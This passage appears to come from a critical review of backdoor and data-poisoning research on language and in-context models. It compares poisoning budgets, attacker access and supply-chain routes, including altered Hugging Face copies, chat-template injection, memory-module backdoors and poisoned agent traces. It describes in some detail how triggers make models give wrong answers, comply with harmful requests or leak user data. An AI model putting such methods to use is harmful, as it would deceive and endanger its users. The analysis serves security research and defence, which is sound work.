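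*ShadowCoT* (2025) provides similar evidence from language models, describing a backdoor that corrupts a model's reasoning. A backdoor trained only on algebra problems had an ASR of 33.1% on arithmetic problems, and one trained on formal proofs reached 30.3% on commonsense questions. The attack worked best on the task it was trained on, and it spread most noticeably within these two pairs of tasks.

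A backdoor that spreads to other tasks can also be easier to notice. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, backdoored language models for one classification task, using a politician's name as one of the triggers. They then trained new output layers for unrelated tasks, as an unsuspecting user might. One resulting classifier, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, labelled 99.88% of triggered entries "Animal". Someone sorting articles about politics would soon notice such errors.

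Zhang, Shen and colleagues largely confined the backdoor to its target task by also training on four other tasks. A sentiment backdoor kept an attack success rate above 99%, while on most of ten further tasks the trigger then barely changed the mix of predicted classes. The attacker didn't need to know those ten tasks in advance. However, the method did not always work, and it lowered the clean accuracy of one model, GPT-2, by up to 4.4 percentage points on the target task. The results suggest that an attacker can't rely on poisoning a single task to make a backdoor task-specific and has to train for it.

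Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, made the attack conditional on the task. The user freezes an image classifier and trains a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, to adapt it to her task. The backdoor is designed to act only when both a learned prompt and the trigger are present. It reached an attack success rate of 98.66% with one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

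The attacker in that setting can simulate the user's training in advance with similar data. An attacker on an in-context model can likewise test the attack on example pairs for the target task, but "otherwise" in the definition above covers every other task a user might think of.

### Does the backdoor reach every task?

For the task-agnostic attack, Abad and colleagues poisoned two tasks, one after the other, hoping the model would learn a more general link between the trigger and the green output. They tried all six ordered pairs of segmentation, low light and deraining. The scores below use the same measures as before.

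| Poisoned tasks, in order | Segmentation | Low light | Deraining | Denoising | Depth | Single object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, low light | 0.48 → 0.02 | 22.26 → 9.75 | 27.16 → 19.64 | 21.60 → 10.17 | 0.94 → 0.36 | 0.57 → 0.00 |
| Segmentation, deraining | 0.48 → 0.31 | 21.91 → 11.42 | 27.94 → 10.13 | 20.99 → 8.72 | 0.93 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.00 |
| Low light, segmentation | 0.37 → 0.16 | 17.48 → 11.45 | 15.72 → 10.64 | 19.73 → 9.59 | 0.80 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
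| Low light, deraining | 0.48 → 0.48 | 21.99 → 15.49 | 27.35 → 10.55 | 20.22 → 12.08 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Deraining, low light | 0.49 → 0.47 | 21.73 → 11.43 | 27.03 → 10.98 | 20.85 → 9.40 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Deraining, segmentation | 0.49 → 0.22 | 21.81 → 11.50 | 27.80 → 10.50 | 21.72 → 10.60 | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.76 |

Performance on the out-of-domain task collapsed completely in three of the six models and hardly changed in the other three. By the paper's definition, only half of these attacks could count as task-agnostic.

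A careful user would probably notice a problem with one of those three. With no trigger present, the model poisoned first on low light and then on segmentation scored 15.72 on clean rainy photographs, 42% below the original model. That drop is larger than the 30% needed to count an attack as successful.

Another model, poisoned on segmentation and then low light, kept most of its clean performance but lost only 27% on triggered deraining, just short of the 30% threshold. Only the model poisoned on segmentation and then deraining loses more than 30% on all six triggered tasks and still does nearly as well as the original on most clean queries. The "13×" figure also comes from this model.

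The evidence on unseen tasks is even more limited, because it comes from a single task that is not entirely new. Wang and colleagues describe segmenting an unfamiliar kind of object as a training task applied to new categories. Painter had already trained on two forms of segmentation, so a backdoor that spreads from segmenting streets and skies to segmenting one new object has generalized only a little. A fairer test would use several out-of-domain tasks, including some unlike anything in the training data.

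### Order, similarity and a "new task"

Abad and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the pairs to task order. They recommend starting with the larger and more complex task, because a complex task learned second may override what the model learned from a simpler one. The deraining and segmentation pair fits this account, since the out-of-domain task collapsed when segmentation came first but survived when segmentation came second.

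The low-light and segmentation pair does not fit this pattern, since the out-of-domain task collapsed in both orders. This may be partly because the model with low light first was damaged in general. Abad and colleagues report only one result for each order, so some of the differences could be chance variation between training runs.

They also trained on deraining and low light together. Triggered scores fell to 10.01 on low light and 10.71 on deraining. Segmentation stayed at 0.49 and single-object segmentation at 0.75, much as in the two models trained on the same tasks in sequence.

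Whether segmentation was among the poisoned tasks seems to matter more than the order in which tasks were poisoned. In every model where segmentation wasn't poisoned, performance on segmentation, depth and single-object segmentation stayed close to normal when the trigger appeared. In models where it was, performance on all three usually fell sharply. The exception is the model poisoned on deraining and then segmentation, where only segmentation got much worse. Poisoning segmentation therefore looks necessary for the backdoor to affect the out-of-domain task in these tests, but it wasn't always enough. This agrees with the similarity account, because the out-of-domain task is a kind of segmentation.

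Abad and colleagues also propose that the model learns the backdoor as a new task, alongside tasks such as denoising and deraining. To test this, they put a backdoor into colorizing black-and-white photographs, which was not one of Painter's training tasks, and measured the trigger's effect on the original six tasks.

In the version with the least data, the trigger lowered the deraining score from 23.42 to 17.47 and the low-light score from 19.41 to 14.05. Task-specific backdoors aimed at other tasks never brought either score this low, so the green square alone is unlikely to explain the results. An attacker can apparently damage performance on a task without having any examples of it. But segmentation stayed at 0.49 and single-object segmentation at 0.80, so the backdoor did not affect the out-of-domain task.

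The attack also harmed the model when no trigger was present. Mean relative error on clean depth queries rose from 0.08 to 0.15, and the score on clean deraining queries fell by 13%.

The paper reports that ten times as much colorization data improved the backdoor, but its results mostly show the opposite. The trigger's effect shrank from 5.4 to 4.2 decibels on low light and from 6.0 to 5.6 on deraining. It grew slightly on depth and single-object segmentation.

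When the attackers poisoned every colorization example, the effect dropped to 1.4 decibels on both low light and deraining, mainly because the model also did badly on clean queries. This is expected, because if every example has the trigger and a green output, the model has little evidence that the two are connected and may learn to always produce green.

These results give the new-task hypothesis only limited support. If the trigger selected a separate task, one might expect it to override the user's example pair, but for segmentation the backdoored model kept following the pair. The results fit better with a link between trigger and output that also depends on the context and carries over more easily to some tasks than to others.

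In the video models studied by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the user's input can also weaken the trigger. The user indicates an object in the first frame with a click, a box or a full outline. Standard poisoning achieved an ASR of under 5%, and the model's attention stayed on the indicated object. An attack designed for these models reached 95.3% with a click and 94.1% with a box, but only 66.1% with an outline. An outline gives the model most of the answer, which makes it harder for the trigger to change that answer. These models do one kind of task, so the comparison with Painter is loose.

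### Unknown tasks before in-context learning

Researchers had already studied attackers who don't know the user's task. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who publishes a pretrained language model. The user downloads it, adds output layers for her own task and fine-tunes the result on her own data, which the attacker doesn't know either. The researchers tested ten types of task and report that the trigger lowered performance by up to 100%.

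BadPre is untargeted, meaning that it makes the answer wrong without controlling which wrong answer the model gives. A targeted attack is harder because the labels don't exist yet when the attacker alters the model. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes how later attacks deal with this. The attacker ties the trigger to a fixed vector, the list of numbers that the pretrained model passes to the user's output layers. Those layers will assign the vector to some label, but the attacker can't tell in advance which one.

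*UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses several triggers and spreads out their vectors, so that different triggers are likely to produce different labels after fine-tuning. An attacker who can query the finished system can then try each trigger to see which label it produces. For example, a spammer could look for the one that makes a filter answer "not spam".

Papers on these attacks also use the term "task-agnostic", but their setting differs from in-context learning. With BadPre and UOR, the task is unknown only until the user trains her model. After that, the model does one task with a fixed set of labels, so what the attacker learns from a few queries remains useful. An in-context model can receive a different task with every request. Its labels are whatever words the current prompt uses, and no trained output layer ties the attacker's vector to one of them, so a trigger that produces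 "not spam" under one prompt may do something else under the next.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which can weaken a backdoor. Wei and colleagues found that backdoors gradually faded as users fine-tuned on more data, but persisted when users froze the model and trained only a small set of prompt parameters. With in-context learning, the user trains no parameters at all, so the weights stay as the attacker left them.

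More recent work on image encoders comes closer to the in-context case. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) considers an attacker who alters only the encoder, which turns images into vectors, without knowing which vision-language model will use it or for what tasks. The trigger is meant to make that model describe something the attacker chose instead of what is in the image. Unlike a spam filter, such a model can answer a different question about each image, so the attacker has to corrupt the vectors without knowing what the user will ask.

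## What the attacker knows about the model and about its use

The attackers who put backdoors into Painter and GPT-J had full access to those models, which security researchers call white-box access. Researchers usually classify attackers by how much access they have. That covers nearly everything about an attacker when the model has one job, but an attacker with full access to a model that accepts any task may still know nothing about how people will use it.

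### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and defines three levels of access, which it applies to both attacker and defender.

| Access | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Has the architecture, weights, training process, settings and training data, like someone who backdoors their own model and then releases it | Has the same things but doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, like someone who trains a model on a public dataset |
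| Grey-box | Has anything in between, such as the power to add examples to part of the training data but no control over the training | Has anything in between, such as the weights but not the training data |
| Black-box | Can only influence the model indirectly, for example by putting stickers on stop signs and hoping that photographs of them end up in the training data | Can only send inputs and look at the outputs |

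The attacker and the defender often have different access. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it, while the person who downloads it is assumed to be able only to query it. That person has the weights, so the assumption is about skill and resources. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the defender almost the opposite access. An auditor has the weights of both the suspect model and the original model, but has no poisoned examples and may not run the suspect model.

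An attacker needs at least grey-box access to plant a backdoor but only black-box access to trigger it (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026, *On the Privacy of LLMs*). Once the backdoor is in place, anyone who knows the trigger and can send text to the model can use it.

Researchers don't apply the labels consistently. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who can only poison some of the training data. Abad, Krček and colleagues would call that attacker grey-box. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also uses "grey-box", and limits the attacker to poisoning at most 3% of the training data. It is therefore safer to list what an attacker has than to rely on the label.

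### Knowing the model and knowing its use

White-box knowledge covers only how the model was built. It doesn't include deployment knowledge, which consists of the user's task, the words she will use for the classes, the demonstrations, the system prompt, the tools and any later training. For example, Kandpal and colleagues give their attacker all the weights but describe the inference procedure as "partially unknown to the attacker".

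An attacker can know about the model without knowing how it is used, or the reverse. An employee of a company that runs a chatbot through another firm's API may know the exact system prompt but have no access to the weights. The publisher of an altered model has all the weights but may never learn who downloaded it. An attacker who plants text on the web may have neither kind of knowledge. In Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, the attacker does not know the architecture, the chat template or anything about the deployment.

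White-box access can partly make up for not knowing how the model will be used. An attacker who publishes the model can write many plausible prompts, test the backdoor on each and retrain the model if it fails, all before release. An outsider who adds documents to someone else's training data can test the backdoor beforehand only on a substitute model.

Later training is harder for an attacker to simulate because it depends on data the user may not have collected yet. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors created by simple data poisoning. This is one reason some attackers alter the weights directly, which requires white-box access.

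### The argument for a white-box attacker

Abad and colleagues assume that the attacker on Painter has white-box access. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Strong pretrained models are public.
2. Fine-tuning one of them is cheap.
3. Whoever fine-tunes a model controls the data, the weights and the settings.
4. White-box access is therefore a realistic assumption.

The first premise is easy to accept because sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face host many pretrained models, and anyone can download one, change it and upload the result.

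The attacks on Painter fine-tuned an existing model, so its original developers had already paid most of the cost of creating it. Each attack took between one hour and six days on a single A100 graphics processor. But Painter has only 371 million parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of fine-tuning the largest public models. Kandpal and colleagues also chose fine-tuning, because training a language model from scratch costs more than most attackers can afford.

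The third premise holds for fine-tuning data but not necessarily for pretraining data. Someone who downloads a language model often gets the weights without the original training data, and so lacks one item on the white-box list. The missing data may not matter much for planting a backdoor, since *BadEdit*, the weight-editing attack on GPT-J, needs only about 15 samples, according to the survey of fine-tuning security.

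The conclusion therefore follows for a malicious publisher, at least for models of moderate size. Das and colleagues consider a model builder who wants to turn users for or against a topic, such as a politician or a company. Nobody else will inspect the data, so this attacker has no reason to keep the poisoned share low and could even poison all of it. Yet across more than 1,000 evaluations, the backdoors had limited success in making models more positive about a topic, which shows that full access does not guarantee a working attack.

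However, many potential attackers aren't publishers. Someone who can only post text or images online and hope that a developer collects them doesn't benefit from the low cost of fine-tuning. White-box attackers exist, as the argument shows, but results obtained with white-box access may not apply to outsiders.

Li, Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most state-of-the-art backdoor research assumed white-box access. In the papers that Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed, the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5% of the training data, and a tenth of the papers used 20%. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also used 20% for instruction tuning, because the attack was weak at 10% for most of its triggers.

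A publisher can easily poison a fifth of the training data, but an outsider probably can't. For a large language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), even 1% is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

### What an outsider can reach

An outsider can poison smaller shares of the training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the images, so whoever takes over an expired address can change what later users download.

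*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public text dataset for training language models.

Whether such an attacker poses a serious threat depends on how the amount of poison needed grows with the training set. If the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training set, larger models are safer because they train on more text, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, the extra text gives no protection.

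### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

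The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered the attack successful if adding the trigger to the same prompts raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, every model ended training with an increase of more than 200, while 100 documents were not enough.

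The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this percentage, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model.

A second experiment used a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The researchers continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, while varying the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many appeared in the same training step.

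For the third behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, both for harmful requests and for switching to German.

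For the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples in it. According to the formula, if the set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR, whatever that ASR is.

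The formula is less reliable for the total number. With a set of 1,000, it predicts an ASR of 80% from about 32 poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues report that exceeding 80% took between 50 and 90. They also warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the same task with 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time when the learning-rate multiplier was 16, and 90 when it was 1. The number needed is "near-constant" only when the training settings stay the same, and an outsider, who doesn't know the learning rate, can't calculate that number in advance.

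### What the result leaves open

All three behaviours are simple, and none depends on the user's task. Gibberish, for example, spoils a translation as much as a film review. Souly and colleagues did not test a task-specific backdoor, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly argues that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

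There is some evidence that harder behaviours need more poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents to try to make an agent run a malicious command, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts.

*PoisonForge* (2026) is closer to the task-specific case, though it attacks instruction tuning. Its attacker wants a model to mention a chosen year, place or person whenever a user asks for one particular task, so the task instruction acts as the trigger. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, were enough for the attack to be broadly effective across several model families. In tests with outputs of different lengths, the effect on other tasks stayed near zero, but longer outputs were harder to poison. The attacker needs to know something about how the model will be used, because the poisoned examples must match a task that users will request.

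Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic later training. In a small test, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This test may exaggerate how fragile the backdoor is, because a developer who didn't know about it would have no particular reason to choose training examples that directly oppose it.

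### Three ways to count a budget

The attacks on Painter show that the apparent size of an attack can depend heavily on the baseline. Abad and colleagues poisoned about a quarter of the training data for each target task, but the original model had trained on 191,517 samples across all its tasks.

| Target task | Poisoned samples | Share of the task's data | Share of the original training data | Loss on the target task |
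|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 121 | 25% | 0.06% | 42.32% |
| Deraining | 3,250 | 25% | 1.70% | 55.94% |
| Segmentation | 5,000 | 25% | 2.61% | 89.80% |

The paper's conclusion combines figures from two different attacks when it states that access to 0.06% of the training data is enough for a loss of up to 55.94%. The 0.06% comes from the low-light attack, which caused a loss of 42.32%, and the 55.94% comes from the deraining attack, which used 27 times as many poisoned samples. The introduction likewise mentions the 121 samples alongside the 13-fold degradation, but the attack that caused that degradation, on segmentation and then deraining, would have used 8,250 samples at the same rates.

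Even with the right loss beside it, the 0.06% figure is misleading because it measures the 121 poisoned samples against the 191,517 samples on which other people had already trained the model. The attacker then retrained the model on the low-light data, which has only 485 samples. The retraining went through this data 5 to 10 times, so the model probably saw each poisoned sample repeatedly. Abad and colleagues report that lower poisoning rates had no significant effect.

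Li, Liu and colleagues use a similar comparison. They report an attack success rate of 91.12% on a question-answering model after an update with 27 poisoned samples, which they count as 0.029% of 92,024 samples. But the model had trained on those 92,024 samples before the update. An attacker who can arrange a separate update has much more control than one who can only add 27 samples to the original training set.

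The poisoned share of the whole corpus is most useful for describing an outsider who controls part of a source, such as some of Wikipedia's text. It shows how thinly the poison is spread and how much clean material a filter would have to search. Evidence from Souly and colleagues suggests that it is a poor predictor of whether the attack will work.

The share of the task's data that the attacker poisons matters most when someone else will look at that data. If a contractor supplied a company with training examples in which a quarter of the photographs had plain green images as their correct outputs, anyone who checked a handful would probably notice. A publisher who does the retraining alone has nobody to hide the data from, and can treat the 25% share as an ordinary training setting.

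The absolute number is a better measure of effort for an attacker who has to write or place each document, but it can't be compared across attackers with different access. *BadEdit* uses 15 samples, far fewer than 250 documents, but its attacker must be able to change the model's weights.

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is always enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The effect grew as they added more clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones. When they kept the total size fixed, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison.

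The explanation may be the same as for the Painter model whose colorization examples were all poisoned. Without clean examples, that model had little evidence that the output depended on the trigger. A publisher can try several mixtures of clean and poisoned examples and keep the one that works best, while an outsider cannot control how much matching clean data the developer adds.

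## How a compromised model reaches its users

Many people who run an open model get it from someone other than its developer, and Abad and colleagues base their attack scenario on this habit. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a developer's pretrained model, adds a backdoor and uploads the altered copy to a site such as Hugging Face. A user downloads the copy, tests it on clean data that she trusts and starts using it.

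The attacker here has white-box access to the model but no contact with its users, so the attacker must guess how they will use it. In *BadNets*, by contrast, the user hired the attacker and described the task.

| Party | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original release | The original release, but not what others do with their copies |
| Redistributor (the attacker) | Everything in the altered copy, including later updates to it | The original model and a download count, but not the user's task or prompts |
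| Hosting site | Which files it scans, lists and removes | The files, but not how people use them |
| User | The task, the prompt, any further training and the software that runs the model | The files, the outputs and usually the original model, if she looks for it |

A malicious provider that serves a model only through an API is in a much stronger position than a redistributor. It receives every prompt, so it has much of the deployment knowledge that a redistributor lacks. It can also change the weights or add hidden instructions between requests, and could even give bad answers only to certain customers, without using a trigger. Users see only the outputs, so they can't examine the model file, and the provider may change the model after they test it.

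Running a model on one's own machines removes the need for a hosting provider, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about Western companies that run Chinese open models locally to keep their data in-house. A developer could release weights that already contain a backdoor, and users would have no clean original to compare them with.

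The redistributor's plan rests on four premises:

1. Users adopt copies from third parties.
2. Nobody can find the hidden behaviour by reading the weights.
3. Tests on clean data miss the trigger.
4. The backdoor survives whatever the user does to the model next.

### Copies from strangers

Developers usually release their models at full numerical precision. Volunteers then quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller, and often publish the results as GGUF files, which hold the weights and settings together. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, count over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. They add that users treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

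Some users want a copy because someone has altered it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safety restrictions. The original developer is unlikely to offer such a version, so these users have to trust a third party.

Attackers exploited this demand in November 2026. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), all five offered "uncensored" models. Two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, where the software running the model never reads. On 26 November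 the attacker updated these two so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the trojan. The other three targeted coding agents, with instructions to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained a very common two-word phrase.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a file identical to one of them still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models, where its page showed 173 downloads.

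"2400+ victims" is too strong, because a download doesn't show that anyone ran the file. The rate of five in 3.27 million also understates how common the problem is among GGUF models, since all five were GGUF models. Among the 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April, the rate is about one in 36,000.

Other incidents involved ordinary malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent published fake models that same week, with files that contained a program for stealing credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no real victims. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports an earlier case, nullifAI, in which models gave attackers remote command access to the computers that loaded them.

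No one reported a trigger trained into the weights in any of these incidents, but researchers have shown that it can be done. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, for example, Mada altered five open models so that they insert malicious code into particular software projects. The incidents show that attackers put altered copies on public sites and that people download them. They don't show whether anyone has spread a weight backdoor this way. A malware scan that found none would be poor evidence either way, because such a backdoor contains no malicious code.

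### Instructions in the chat template

The November attackers used the chat template, a small program that comes with the model. The template turns a conversation into the format the model learned in training, marking which parts come from the system, the user and the model. It runs on every request, before the model processes any text.

Fogel and colleagues had described this kind of attack in February. Their attacker needs no access to the training data or to the user's machines and leaves the weights alone. The only requirement is the ability to publish a file that people will download. Let $m$ be the conversation, $\mathcal{T}(m)$ the text that the original template produces from it, $\tau$ the trigger phrase and $\pi$ the attacker's instruction. The altered template produces

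$$\mathcal{T}'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{if the user's latest message contains } \tau \\ \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The instruction comes before even the developer's own system prompt, and models learn to give text in that position high priority.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each condition. The trigger was an ordinary request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The Qwen models did best, at 25.3%, while GPT-OSS fell to 4.4%. The trigger alone and the altered template alone made little difference, with an average change of 1.7 percentage points. Without the trigger, the altered template's output is identical to the original's, so any change in that condition must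 be chance variation.

A second attack made the models include a web address the attacker chose. It succeeded 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment, and 67% when it was encoded. The abstract's figure of more than 80% therefore leaves out encoded addresses, the hardest case.

A template attacker can state the target task in plain language and leave the model to apply the instruction to whatever prompt arrives, so they don't need to train a backdoor in advance to handle unknown prompts. This should work better in models that follow instructions more faithfully. Fogel and colleagues did find higher success rates in such models, though they don't claim to have shown the cause. They measured accuracy only on factual questions, so it is unclear how well the models would confine such an instruction to one task.

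Unlike a weight backdoor, a template backdoor is readable text, and restoring the developer's template removes it completely. The attack succeeds because few people inspect the template. The added code was under ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered model that the researchers uploaded. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

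### Memory modules

Some recent models keep part of their learned knowledge in a separate memory. For each short run of tokens, the model looks up stored values in a large table and adds some of them to its ongoing computation. In a design called Engram, the contribution at position $t$ is roughly

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \alpha_t W_o \mathbf{e}_t$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ holds the retrieved values, the matrix $W_o$ transforms them, and the gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much gets through. The same run of tokens always retrieves the same values, whatever surrounds it. That is convenient for an attacker who doesn't know the rest of the prompt.

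*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, put backdoors into this memory and left the rest of the model (the backbone) unchanged. In a small test model with 14.2 million parameters, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.6%, and the backdoor went off on 0.1% of inputs without the trigger. Replacing the retrieved values with clean ones reduced the ASR to 0.15%, so the backdoor depended on the memory.

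They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a public model with 176 billion parameters, to make it comply with harmful requests. They changed 0.019% of the parameters, all in the parts that transform and gate the memory table's values, and left the table itself unchanged. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the 115 requests in one benchmark and 64.0% of the 50 in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. They trained a separate copy for each benchmark, but the copy trained for the second also complied with 45.0% of the requests in the first. On 100 ordinary factual questions, that copy scored 84% and the original model 87%, a gap that a user would probably overlook.

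Comparing only the backbone with the original would reveal no difference in either model. The researchers therefore built a checker that compares all the relevant files, including the memory, with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one.

Checking a model against the developer's release can detect tampering by a redistributor, but it doesn't protect users if the developer's release was malicious from the start. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that signatures and other records of origin improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. These records also do little for someone who wants an "uncensored" copy, because that copy is supposed to differ from the developer's.

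### Reading the weights and testing on clean data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detection inherently challenging but presents a practical scanner for open models. The second premise, that nobody can find hidden behaviour in the weights, is therefore too strong as stated.

Detection can also fail by raising too many false alarms. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on another. The researchers attribute this to calibration data that didn't match the tasks the agents were doing. Few users of a model that accepts any task could supply data that matches everything they might ask of it. A threat model is easier to defend if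 it assumes only that most users can't yet tell a backdoored copy from a clean one by its weights.

Whether clean tests miss the trigger depends on how common the trigger is. A random string will almost never turn up in a test set, but then someone has to put it into the input later. The template attack avoids this by using phrases that users type themselves, which makes them more likely to appear in a test. If a share $f$ of ordinary requests contains the phrase, a test with $n$ requests includes it at least once with probability

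$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For a phrase in 1% of requests and a test of 500, that is over 99%.

The user could still miss the backdoor. With the average accuracies from the template experiment, errors on 1% of the questions would lower her score by about 0.75 percentage points, from 89.6% to 88.9%. She would have to read individual answers to find the errors, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. She can also test only the tasks she has in mind, and good results on those are little evidence that the model is safe on others.

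### Three ways into an agent's training

An honest developer can also produce a compromised model if an attacker has already tampered with the training data or base model. Boisvert and colleagues compare three such attackers. Each targets a developer who fine-tunes a language model into an agent using traces, or step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. When the trigger appears, the finished agent sends the user's private information to the attacker's server.

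The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) on two benchmarks, τ-Bench for customer service with software tools and WebArena for web browsing. The table gives the results.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison | ASR, customer service | ASR, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the traces | 100 traces (2.5%); 454 web samples (1%) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Model publisher | The base model, but none of the later data | 50% of the base model's fine-tuning data; 25% for the web | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
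| Owner of a website or tool | Content that an agent meets while collecting traces | 200 samples (5%); 1,242 web samples (2.3%) | 100% | 91.7% |

The three attackers don't need to know the exact training run, but they do need to know something about how the model will eventually be used. The agent can act only through the commands its software accepts, so the attacker must know the format of those commands and of the agent's observations.

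The data supplier's attack had a sharp threshold. In customer service, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97.1%. A supplier who can't test the training run therefore has reason to send more than the minimum.

In the pretrain-then-share chain, the model publisher is the redistributor. This experiment offers the most direct evidence that a backdoor can survive further training by users. For customer service, the researchers poisoned a model on shop tasks, then fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean examples that mixed airline tasks with general tool use. The attack success rate (ASR) on airline tasks stayed above 90%, so the backdoor survived both the fine-tuning and the change from shop to airline tasks. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning to further train a model with 5% poison, rewarding it for completing clean shop tasks.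 Its success on those tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

The backdoor probably lasted because training on clean traces without the trigger doesn't push the model to change what it does when the trigger appears, whereas the later training that nearly erased Souly and colleagues' backdoor directly opposed it. Heavy poisoning may also have helped the backdoor last in Boisvert and colleagues' base models, and a backdoor from a lightly poisoned source might not last as well.

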